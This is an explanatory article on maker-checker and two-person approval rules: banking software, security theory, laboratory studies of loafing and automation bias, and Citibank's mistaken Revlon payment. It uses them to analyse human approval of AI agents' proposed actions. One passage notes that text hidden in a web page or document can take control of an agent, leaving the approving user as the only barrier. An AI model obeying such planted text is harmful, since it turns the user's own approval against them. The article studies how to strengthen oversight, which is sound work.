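# Maker-checker, four-eyes and two-person rules as precedents for human approval of AI-proposed actions

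## What maker-checker, four-eyes and two-person rules are

Maker-checker, four-eyes and two-person rules prevent any one person from carrying out certain actions alone. Banks apply them to payments, nuclear forces to weapons, hospitals to dangerous medicines and software teams to changes in shared code. Many AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or editing files, now work under a similar rule, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves it. The older fields have long experience with second approvers, including some who approve without checking.

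### One payment from entry to release

Under a maker-checker rule, one party prepares an action and a different party approves it afterwards. Suppose a customer asks a small American bank to wire $80,000 to a supplier. A clerk enters the amount, the supplier's name and the account number. The clerk is the maker, who prepares the payment but may not send it alone. Once submitted, the payment waits in a queue until a second employee, the checker, opens it and approves or rejects it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) uses these two terms in advice to Citi's business customers, and Oracle's *Transaction Authorization*, a manual for lending software, defines them similarly.

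The maker cannot approve their own entry. Another version of Oracle's *Transaction Authorization* states that this applies even to users with checker rights. Two clerks can therefore check each other's work, each acting as maker on some payments and checker on others. If the checker rejects an entry, the maker, not the checker, corrects it and posts it again. If the checker changed the account number and then approved the payment, they would have become its maker, and nobody would have checked the new number.

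Software can only compare logins, so the rule depends on each login belonging to one person. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist for US bank examiners, covers whether anyone authorized to send wires has more than one set of credentials, and whether the people who grant access rights are separate from those who originate and approve payments. Otherwise an employee could create a login for a fictitious checker and use it to approve their own payment. The software can also wrongly reject a valid checker. Oracle's *Error Message Shown When Authorising Payment* (2023) records a fault in which a second user tried to approve a colleague's payment and got the message "Maker cannot authorize".

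Banks also limit the amount each employee may enter or approve, the hours when the system accepts instructions, and the countries beneficiaries can be in. These limits matter because the bank can't stop the money after approval. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large payments, settlement is "immediate, final, and irrevocable" according to the FDIC, and a single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99. The Michigan Office of Credit Unions' *Wire Transfers* (2018) rates outgoing wires as riskier than incoming ones because the sending institution no longer controls where the funds end up.

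Afterwards a third employee compares the bank's own books with the account statement. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance from the US credit union regulator, lists initiating, approving and reconciling among the jobs that a larger institution should give to different people. Maker-checker is one application of this general principle, called separation of duties, which divides a process so that no one person controls all the steps that an error or a fraud needs to succeed.

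Some transactions don't need a checker. In Surecomp's trade-finance software, an administrator can give a user an "own amount", below which the user needs no one else's approval. This is a standing permission, a rule set in advance that allows a whole class of actions without further approval. The maker-checker rule in Oracle's lending software applies to manual transactions and exempts automated ones. That exemption looks sensible for a program that repeats the same approved calculation every night, though less so for an AI agent, which is also automated but chooses each action anew.

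### Sequential approval and joint action

The wire payment is an example of sequential approval, in which one party proposes an action and another approves it later. In joint action, two people do the same thing together, and neither is the proposer. The two-person rule is a form of joint action that requires two qualified people to be present and act together, so that neither is ever alone with the thing being protected.

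In joint action, the second person watches the act as it happens, whereas a sequential approver looks at a description of an act that has not happened yet. The approver usually reads the description on a screen, perhaps in another building and with many more waiting. Relying on a description makes sequential approval practical for everyday business, but if the description is misleading, even a careful approver can make a mistake.

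Banks use sequential approval for payments. Software teams use it too. A programmer submits a proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged. Nuclear forces use joint action, with rules that forbid anyone to be alone near a weapon. Hospitals use both. A pharmacist verifies a prescription after a doctor has written it, which is sequential. Two nurses checking a high-risk drug at the bedside are closer to joint action, though in practice one nurse may prepare the dose and the other only confirm it.

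The labels don't reliably show which structure is in use. The four-eyes principle is the broadest, a general requirement that at least two people see and agree to an action, and it fits either structure. SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, uses the phrase in its security controls (as reposted by Securitm) alongside a requirement that submitting and approving a transaction be separate roles. Oracle's *Maker* topic, in the manual for its Flexcube investment software, equates maker-checker with "dual control", a term that could equally describe two officers turning keys.

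### Honest mistakes and dishonest insiders

Organizations require a second person for two different purposes. The first is to catch honest mistakes. Kayhan starts from this purpose, reasoning that people are imperfect however clever, trusted or well trained they are. The second is to stop an insider who is dishonest, or whom someone else has compromised through bribery, threats or a stolen password. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state security standard, is based on the second purpose. It assumes that two authorized people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone.

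The best way to catch mistakes is an independent check, in which the checker works out the answer without first seeing the maker's. Microsoft's *Rekey Verification Stage* describes one for payment messages. The software blanks out chosen fields, and the verifier has to type in values that exactly match the original. Most approvals are primed checks, in which the checker has already seen the maker's figure and judges whether it looks right. This is easier, but it is a worse test. Even retyping can fail to catch a shared miss, an error that both parties overlook for the same reason. For example, if both clerks work from the same wrong invoice, both will type the same wrong account number.

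To stop a dishonest insider, the checker needs independence of interest, which means gaining nothing from the payment and having no reason to fear or favor the maker. Two old friends who sit together and know the customers well may be excellent at catching a mistyped digit but useless against a fraud they have planned together. The NCUA's guidance allows the reverse case by letting a credit union with few staff rely on a member of its board or supervisory committee to approve wires. That person is outside the daily work and probably has little to gain from a clerk's scheme, but may not know what a normal payment to a given supplier looks like.

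An independent checker still has to pay attention, though. The argument from collusion assumes that a thief needs an accomplice, but the thief does not need one if the checker habitually approves everything. An approval given without examination is a formal approval, commonly called a rubber stamp, and in a sequential system it protects against neither danger. Joint action offers a little more protection, since a second person in the room may notice something without having set out to check.

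People can become less attentive without acting in bad faith. Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility for the result, and it can affect the maker as much as the checker. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Neither is visible in an approval log, because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry. The useful measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that a checker stops. One way to measure it is a seeded test, in which someone plants a known error among real cases and sees whether the checkers notice.

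### The idea in theory

In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, gave the principle a general form. It proposed eight design principles for secure systems, including separation of privilege, and argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. The paper's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Two keys protect against both mistakes and dishonesty as long as each key-holder exercises some judgment. The lock cannot ensure this, because it also opens for people who aren't paying attention.

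Economists came to the same division from a different problem, the manager who makes decisions with other people's money. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split a decision into four steps:

- initiation, which means generating proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation;
- monitoring, which covers measuring performance and setting rewards.

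They grouped initiation with implementation as "decision management", since the same people usually do both, and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesized that when the people deciding do not bear most of the financial consequences, organizations survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. The owner of a small shop can safely do both, because the owner bears the loss from a bad decision. A board ratifies a salaried executive's decisions because the executive does not bear most of that loss. For the wire payment, the clerk initiates, the checker ratifies and the person who reconciles the account does part of the monitoring.

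In a footnote, Fama and Jensen also distinguished joint arrangements, where several people share a decision, as on a committee, from sequential ones, where different people handle different parts of it, as in a hierarchy. They observed that large organizations let people with "specific knowledge", detailed information that is hard to pass on, initiate decisions. Whoever ratifies a decision will therefore often know less about it than whoever proposed it. Fama and Jensen were concerned with conflicts of interest, where a disinterested ratifier can still do good despite knowing less. The gap in knowledge is more damaging when an approval step is meant to catch mistakes.

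In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version into computer security. Military security policy was mostly about keeping secrets, but they argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct and rely on separation of duty to do so. In their example, an employee who can order goods, record their arrival and authorize payment can pay a fictitious company for goods that never existed. If different employees handle these steps, they have to conspire to commit the fraud. Computer scientists, auditors and US government bodies convened a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

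Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, did not accept Clark and Wilson's formal rules. They examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty but failed both those rules and the US government's criteria for secure computers. They were interested in dynamic separation of duty, where what a person may do depends on what has already happened in the particular case. The two clerks who check each other's payments work under this kind of restriction, so fixed lists of makers and checkers would not describe how their office works, though they would be simpler to verify.

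### The wording of the US standard

NIST, the US standards institute, covers separation of duties and dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organization to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights to match. It is meant to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". For example, staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. Control AC-3(2), on dual authorization, is narrower. It applies to whichever commands or actions the organization chooses, and the mechanism must "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". NIST also calls this "two-person control".

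The stated purpose of AC-3(2) is to reduce insider threats. Its guidance advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, to make collusion harder, and to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. The previous revision, preserved on Tenable's *AC 3(2)* page, did not require dual authorization in such emergencies. Release 5.2.0 of August 2025 appears to have changed neither control, based on the list of changes in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page that NIST keeps up to date.

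AC-3(2) does not require either individual to examine the command. Two people who each click a button within a second of the message appearing have complied. This is defensible as a control against a lone insider, since it at least forces a second login. But it is a poor control against mistakes, because catching them depends on someone examining the command.

### When the maker is an AI agent

The bank clerk copied a customer's instruction, and the checker could compare the entry with it. An AI agent often has no such document. When a user asks it to tidy a project folder, the agent has to infer which files count as clutter and whether the user would mind losing last year's drafts. When it reaches an action it may not take alone, it shows a permission prompt, a message asking the person to allow that one action. The action is correct if it matches what the user intended, which the user may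 never have spelled out.

This gives the user one advantage over a bank's checker, because nobody knows better what the user meant. But the user lacks much of what Fama and Jensen call specific knowledge, because the agent has read the files and run the earlier commands, and the user mostly has not. The user may also have to rely on the agent's own account of why the next command is necessary.

Human approval of an agent's actions also changes the number of people involved. NIST's catalogue refers to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent running under its user's account fits the second description. On that reading, the agent and its user count as one authorized individual, and dual authorization would require another person. The person answering the approval prompt has usually also requested the work and wants it finished. That is tolerable when the risk is an honest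 misunderstanding. It offers less protection when text hidden in a web page or document has taken control of the agent, because the user is then the only barrier and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

Official guidance on AI agents is unfinished. NIST describes AI agents as able to plan, adapt and execute tasks, and multi-agent systems as working with limited human supervision. It is adapting its control catalogue to such systems in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As of October 2026, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals.

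Users who tire of prompts can grant standing permissions, much as the trade-finance software lets small sums through. But a command's name is a much poorer guide to what the command can destroy than a payment's amount is to what the payment can cost. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, and their advice applies well to standing permissions.

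Their glossary also includes "prescript", a term that fits the permission prompt well. It means a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which introduces "an opportunity for human judgment". A prompt can provide only the opportunity. The agent proceeds and the log is identical whether the user reads the command, works out what it would do and compares that with what they wanted, or presses yes because the last thirty requests were harmless. This raises the question of when a person's approval of an action proposed by someone or something else amounts to scrutiny of it.

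## How much a second checker adds in theory and in the laboratory

The usual argument for a second checker is that if one person catches most errors, another should catch most of the rest. This holds if the two people work equally hard and miss different things. Psychologists have tested pairs since the 1990s and found that both assumptions often fail.

### Two people who miss different errors

Suppose a batch of payments contains 100 errors, and each of two people has a detection rate of d. One person finds 100d errors and leaves 100(1 − d). If the other person's misses have nothing to do with the first person's, they find the same share d of what is left. Both people then miss only (1 − d)² of the errors, so together they find a share of

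1 − (1 − d)²

If two people each independently detect 70% of errors (d = 70%), then out of 100 errors the first finds 70, the second finds 21 of the remaining 30, and the pair finds 91. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the same example and adds a third person, who does as much checking as the second but raises the total only to 97.3%.

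If two checkers each independently catch a share d of errors, the second adds d(1 − d) to the share caught. This gain peaks at 25 percentage points when d is 50% and falls to less than 5 points when d is 95%. Even at 95%, though, the second checker cuts the errors that get through from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, which may justify a salary if each error is an irrevocable wire transfer.

A maker-checker system provides two checks only if the maker reviews their own entry before submitting it. A maker who leaves all the checking to the checker has a detection rate of zero, so the organization is relying on one check while assuming it has two.

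Errors that both clerks miss for the same reason reduce the gain further. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors come from wrong invoices that both clerks work from, so neither can see them. Each clerk still finds 70 errors, which is 87.5% of the 80 visible ones. At that rate, the second clerk finds about 9 of the 10 visible errors that the first missed. The pair finds 79 errors instead of 91, and the second clerk contributes less than half as much as before despite being just as careful.

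Two people can miss the same errors even when they share no documents and never speak. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why, using safety systems with two separate channels, either of which can shut down a plant. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, we can't assume that both fail together only once in a million, because some demands are harder than others. When one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

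The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and a checker finds 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, which still averages 70%. A pair finds 99.75% of the easy errors and 69.75% of the hard ones, or about 85% overall, instead of the 91% they would find if every error had a 70% chance of detection. In general, the share that both people miss is (1 − d)², where d is the average detection rate, plus the variance of the detection rate across errors. Here the variance is 0.25², or 6.25 percentage points, which is the whole shortfall.

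Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case where multiplying is legitimate, in which one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code sits beside a much simpler hard-wired one. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has any fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. No human checker could meet this condition. A fixed cap on the size of a payment might, though it would protect against only one kind of error.

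### When both people ease off

The formula also assumes that people work as hard in a pair as they would alone. Suppose that social loafing reduces each person's detection rate from d to kd, where k is below 1. The pair now finds

1 − (1 − kd)² = 2kd − k²d²

This beats one person working alone at full effort only if 2kd − k²d² is greater than d. Dividing by d and rearranging gives

d < (2k − 1)/k²

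If working in a pair makes each person a quarter less effective, k is 0.75, and the pair finds more errors than one person alone only if each would find less than about 89% alone. Two people who would each find 70% alone find 52.5% each when paired and 77.4% together, so the second person adds 7 points instead of the 21 they would add if neither lost effectiveness. Two people who would each find 95% alone find only 92% together. If k is 0.5 or lower, a pair never finds more than one person alone.

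The result is different if only the checker makes less effort. The maker still finds 70 errors, and a checker who catches errors at three-quarters of the usual rate finds about 16 of the other 30, for a total of 86. The pair finds fewer errors than one careful person only if the maker also relaxes because someone else will check the work. With more people, the losses from reduced effort can exceed the gains from extra checks, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued about nuclear security forces.

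### The good proposals that a second approval blocks

Checkers also reject good proposals. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of arranging fallible decision makers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both people approve it. In a polyarchy, either person's approval is enough, as when an inventor turned down by one firm takes the idea to another. If each person approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

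Suppose two approvers independently pass 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Requiring both to approve reduces the share of bad proposals that pass from 20% to 4%, but it also reduces the share of good ones that pass from 90% to 81%. If one approval were enough, 99% of good proposals and 36% of bad ones would pass.

The value of a second approval depends on what each kind of mistake costs and how common bad proposals are. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals are good, and each good one is worth $1,000. Requiring a second approval loses 8.1 good proposals, worth $8,100, to stop 1.6 bad ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad proposal costs more than about $5,060. If just 1 proposal in 100 is bad, the break-even cost rises to about $55,700. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) reaches the same conclusion in general terms: scrutiny is worth less when proposals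 are better, and any scrutiny is a waste when the batch is extremely good.

The 1988 paper also accounts for the work of evaluating proposals. In the office with 90 good proposals, the second approver in a hierarchy reviews only the 83 that the first one passed. A committee that requires unanimity would accept the same proposals, but both members would have to read all 100.

This model treats a blocked proposal as lost, which is harsher than the practice in most offices. A bank's maker can usually correct a rejected payment and resubmit it, so the rejection only causes a delay. But the model helps explain why approval that is only a formality persists. An approver who passes everything blocks no good business, so hardly anyone has a reason to complain until something goes wrong.

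### Sharing the job of watching a machine

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have tested pairs for years, often with a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Participants do mental arithmetic to order chemicals, and open and close valves in the right sequence to change coolant. Meanwhile, an automated system reports on one reaction chamber after another, giving its state and planned action. To verify a report, the participant has to click on two readings and compare the raw data with the report. A chamber disappears after five seconds if the participant does nothing.

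Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, assigned 46 people to three groups. One group worked alone. The other two believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same automation, and one of these also expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. People who believed they had a crewmate and expected no feedback checked less than the others and missed more of the unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced the effect.

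*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether two people who each check less still do better together than one person working alone. Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, each saw 144 reports in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, while those who thought they were sharing the job checked 85. Pairs checked 125 if a report counts as checked when either partner checked it, but the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. Pairs were ahead in the first eight minutes, but then the people working alone improved and those with partners slackened slightly.

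The automation in that experiment never failed, so the results measure how much people checked but not how well they detected failures. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured both. Some participants worked alone, some worked in pairs and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team, and some worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards. Those in pairs who expected no individual feedback each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together did no better than one person working alone. Those who expected individual feedback each did about as well as people working alone, and two partners together did better than one person.

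A drop of 25% means a k of 0.75, and the 2016 figures give almost the same value, since 85 is about three-quarters of 112. At that level, the formula still predicts a small advantage for the pair unless a lone worker would catch more than 89%. In the 2016 experiment, people working alone checked 78% of the reports. From that figure, the formula predicts that a pair would cover 83% if both loafed and 95% if both worked independently at full effort. The pairs actually covered 87%. Loafing probably destroyed about half of the gain from adding a second person, and 36 people were too few to confirm the other half, so the non-significant result doesn't show that the second person was useless.

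The feedback result is probably the most useful for anyone designing an approval step, because participants only had to expect feedback for it to work. An ordinary approval log doesn't create that expectation, because it records who approved each payment but nobody tells the checker which approvals were mistakes, except after a disaster.

### One inspector after another

In those experiments both partners watched the same process at the same time, whereas an approver usually comes second and often sees what the maker decided. According to Cymek, a 2022 study with Manzey tested this order in the chemical-plant setting, again with other tasks to do. Neither person loafed when the second could not see the first's verdicts. When the verdicts were visible and the first person was highly reliable, the second person checked much less, and did not put the saved effort into the task that was theirs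 alone. Even so, the pairs found more defects than individuals did.

A 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs found the same sensitivity to a colleague's record. People spent less time proofreading a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Spending less time was reasonable given the evidence they had, and for any one document it usually does no harm, but it fails on the rare occasions when the reliable colleague is wrong.

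The 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, which let the software record how much of the image they searched and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained a target, and a coloured frame warned participants who were taking too long.

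In the first of the two experiments, 60 people worked alone or in pairs, and nobody saw a partner's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Individuals in pairs found somewhat more, about 50% in the first position and 46% in the second, though these differences could be chance. Together, the pairs found 70.9%. That is more than the 63.7% expected from two independent people with the solo rate (the paper prints 64.9%), but slightly less than the 72.6% expected from two independent people with the individual rates seen in pairs. The pairs were therefore about as good as independent checkers, with little sign of loafing or shared misses.

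In the other experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from a partner. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. They found an average of 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, not clearly fewer than the 3.21 found by people working alone. The pairs' combined score was 67%, which may be too high because it adds the finds of a first inspector to those of a second inspector who had never seen the first one's marks.

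Pairs also raised more false alarms than single inspectors in both experiments. Over the whole session, they raised 3.0 against 1.6 when nobody saw marks, and 4.3 against 1.6 when second inspectors saw them. Sah and Stiglitz described this drawback, which arises because an image counts as clear only if both inspectors pass it.

A similar experiment, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), replaced the human partner with a robot. In it, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently marked the defects already. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, all in the last quarter. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2.

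Both groups moved the window over almost the whole board, and both rated their effort as high. The students working with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. Software that records whether an approver opened a file or scrolled to the end would not detect this kind of inattention.

The students working after the robot may have missed defects as much because there were few left to find as because of social loafing. Students working alone had 96 defects to find. Those working after the robot had only five, because the robot had marked the rest, and they went through 240 boards without finding anything new.

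### Crews and automation bias

Aviation researchers asked whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Skitka began by measuring the bias itself in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted gauges the students knew were always accurate, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100.

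Another experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews. The aid again left six events unannounced and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure.

Skitka also tried other remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect, and neither did telling people during training that they must verify every instruction. Explaining the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 under ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed.

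The crews were at a disadvantage, however, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A co-pilot who noticed something had to stop their own work and interrupt the pilot. Many real approvers are in a similar position because they have their own work to finish.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed, which weakens the case that accountability solves the problem. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

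The table sets these results beside the formula. The percentages are shares of reports checked, targets found or events noticed.

| Task | One person alone | Two independent people, by the formula | Pairs in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking automation during other work (Cymek and colleagues) | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| Searching images without a partner's marks (Cymek) | 40% | 64% | 71% |
| Searching images after the marks stopped (Cymek) | 36% | 59% | 67% |
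| Noticing flight events that the aid missed (Skitka) | about 69% | about 90% | no better than one person |

Pairs matched the formula when the search was hard and they had nothing else to do, but fell short of it when they had other work and a machine that was nearly always right. Cymek suspects that workload explains the difference, but the tasks varied in too many other ways to be sure. A bank's checker with a long queue, or a programmer who answers an AI agent's prompts while writing something else, seems closer to the pairs who fell short.

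### Rare errors and planted ones

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In visual search experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, participants missed about 30% of targets when only 1 image in 100 contained one, and the miss rate fell as targets became more common. Later studies that Cymek cites also found this effect among newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening.

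Some of these misses are easy to correct. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets when they could change their answer, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses rather than failures to see the target. A short delay between approval and release might let checkers correct those mistakes, but it would do little for a checker who has stopped looking.

Sequential checking makes errors even rarer for the checker. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and the maker finds and corrects 70 of them before submitting. The checker then faces 30 errors in 10,000, or about 1 in 333. A checker's detection rate tends to fall as the maker improves and errors become rarer, so an organization cannot measure it once and put it into the formula as a constant. The same would apply to an AI agent whose proposals become more reliable every few months while the person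 approving them stays the same.

Airports respond with threat image projection, in which software inserts fake images of weapons and other threats into the X-ray pictures of real bags. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases, adding 20 fakes for every 1,000 means a checker sees an error, real or fake, about once every 50 cases. Cymek suggests planting targets to improve the low detection rates in the 2024 experiments, though those experiments did not test this.

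Seeded tests also measure each checker's detection rate, so the organization can tell checkers how well they are doing. This advantage may matter more outside airports. Individual feedback of this kind restored the pairs' advantage in the 2018 experiments.

Planted errors give only a rough measure of how many errors a checker catches. A checker who catches 35 of 50 has a measured rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Comparing two checkers fairly could take hundreds of planted errors, each of which takes time and has to be stopped before it becomes a real payment. Planted errors must also resemble real ones. A checker who learns to recognize them will score well without getting better at the job, and one who expects an error in every batch may start rejecting more good proposals.

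### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or volunteers from a university pool, and most sessions lasted about an hour. Participants faced no consequences for missing an error. Trained staff know which errors are typical and where to look for them, which should raise their detection rate. But they have also learned over years that the maker is usually right, which could lower it.

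Cymek said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that people in a laboratory know someone is watching them, and that motivation drops much further in long shifts of routine work with little feedback. But researchers at the University of Münster have found that people in groups sometimes try harder than they would alone, in workplaces as well as in experiments, mainly when they feel that the others depend on them. A checker who has never found an error in a colleague's work is unlikely to feel that the colleague depends on them.

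Evidence from working professionals is mixed. Of the mammography studies Cymek reviews, some found that a second radiologist detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the benefit. A Dutch screening programme did marginally better when the second radiologist could not see the first one's reading. None of these studies measured effort, so they cannot show whether the radiologists were loafing or the remaining cancers were too hard for either to see.

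The experiments also leave out dishonesty. Every error in them was either accidental or planted by researchers who were not trying to get it past a particular person. A fraudulent maker will choose an error that the checker tends to miss, so the checker's average detection rate is of little use for predicting how often the checker will catch fraud.

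## Payment approval in banking and Citibank's mistaken Revlon transfer

Bank staff handle real money under rules that regulators inspect, unlike volunteers in a laboratory. When an approval goes badly wrong, a court sometimes reconstructs what each person saw and believed, as happened after three people working for Citibank approved a payment of about $894 million in 2020 that none of them meant to send.

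### How banks build the rule into software

A bank's payment software assigns rights to each employee's account. Oracle's *Automatic Authorization*, part of a manual for its Flexcube software, describes a strict arrangement in which one group of users can enter information, another can authorize it, and nobody has both rights. Oracle's lending software has a looser rule that only bars users from approving their own entries. The strict arrangement is easier to audit, but a small office may not have enough staff for it.

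Oracle's *Security Management*, a chapter of another Flexcube manual, describes how a bank can set one maximum amount for transactions a user enters and another for those the user approves. An approver who exceeds the limit sees a message but can click OK and continue. The limit is therefore only a reminder, and it depends on the approver's attention, which is already in doubt. The bank can also require a one-time PIN for large transactions, which helps establish who is approving a payment but not whether they have read it.

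Flexcube also keeps an audit trail. It stores the names of the user who entered a record and the user who authorized it, with the date and time of each step, according to another version of Oracle's chapter. Investigators can use this to identify who approved a payment, but they need emails and testimony to learn the approver's reasons.

Flexcube can let the person who enters a record authorize it at the same time, which some offices want. The bank chooses which tasks qualify and up to what amount, and it can exclude backdated transactions and payments to third parties. A second user must authorize this exemption from the maker-checker rule before it takes effect, but does not have to authorize the transactions made under it.

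### What the Basel Committee requires

The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for these controls. Its texts don't bind banks directly, but national regulators build on them. The committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which is still current, requires banks to separate duties and not to give staff conflicting responsibilities, such as both approving a disbursement and paying out the money. Banks should identify any remaining conflicts, keep them small and have someone independent monitor them. The framework also lists approval of transactions above set limits, verification and reconciliation as everyday controls.

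The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) updated principles that date from 2003. The principles warn that people with conflicting duties can conceal losses and errors unless the bank has dual controls or other countermeasures. They also recommend that staff spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties. Someone else then does the job and may discover a fraud that the absent employee had to work every day to keep hidden.

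Neither text sets a standard for how closely a checker must examine a payment. The FDIC checklist comes a little closer to addressing this by suggesting that US examiners watch or interview the staff who send wires. It covers both primary and backup systems.

### The Revlon payment, step by step

Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan that the cosmetics company Revlon took out in 2016, which meant it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, five of those lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a different Revlon loan. Lenders in such an exchange usually receive only the interest owed so far in cash, and their principal moves to the new loan. Judge Jesse Furman described what happened next in his February 2021 decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire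 Transfers*.

Citibank managed the loan in Flexcube, which could not easily pay some lenders and leave out others. In a similar exchange in June, the bank had paid interest to every lender because paying only those involved would have required a "very manual process". It planned to do the same in August, at a cost of about $7.8 million. The lenders were not expecting interest until August 28.

To make Flexcube calculate the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan. By default, the software would then send the principal to the lenders, so staff had to direct it to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money inside Citibank. The bank's instructions told staff to enter the wash account in three fields, labeled Front, Fund and Principal.

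The bank required three people to approve the payment, a procedure it called six-eye review. The maker and the checker worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company, and the final approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware.

- The maker entered the wash account in the Principal field and left Front and Fund unset, believing that the one field was enough.
- The checker looked at the entry, saw the wash account in the Principal field and believed the same thing. The checker then asked the manager for approval by email, with a note that the principal was set to wash.
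- The manager replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to wash.

The checker then went back to Flexcube to release the payment. A warning appeared that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The checker intended to send funds, because the lenders were due their interest, and continued. The warning gave no amount, so it would have been the same for a payment of $7.8 million as for one more than a hundred times that size.

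Citibank discovered the error the next day. Even then, the manager at first told colleagues that Flexcube was malfunctioning and ignoring the wash account. All three employees had apparently been sincere, and the manager found a software fault easier to believe than a mistake in the settings.

### Why the third approver did not help

The third approver added almost no protection because all three shared the mistaken belief that one field was enough. Anyone who believed this would have approved the entry however carefully they read it, and a fourth approver from the same team would probably have done the same. One person who knew about the other two fields could have stopped it.

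Before examining anything, the manager was told that the principal would go to the wash account. This weakened the check further by priming the manager, whose reply repeated the conclusion almost word for word. An independent check would have started from the purpose of the transaction. The manager could have worked out from the loan records that about $7.8 million should leave the bank, then compared that figure with the total Flexcube was about to send.

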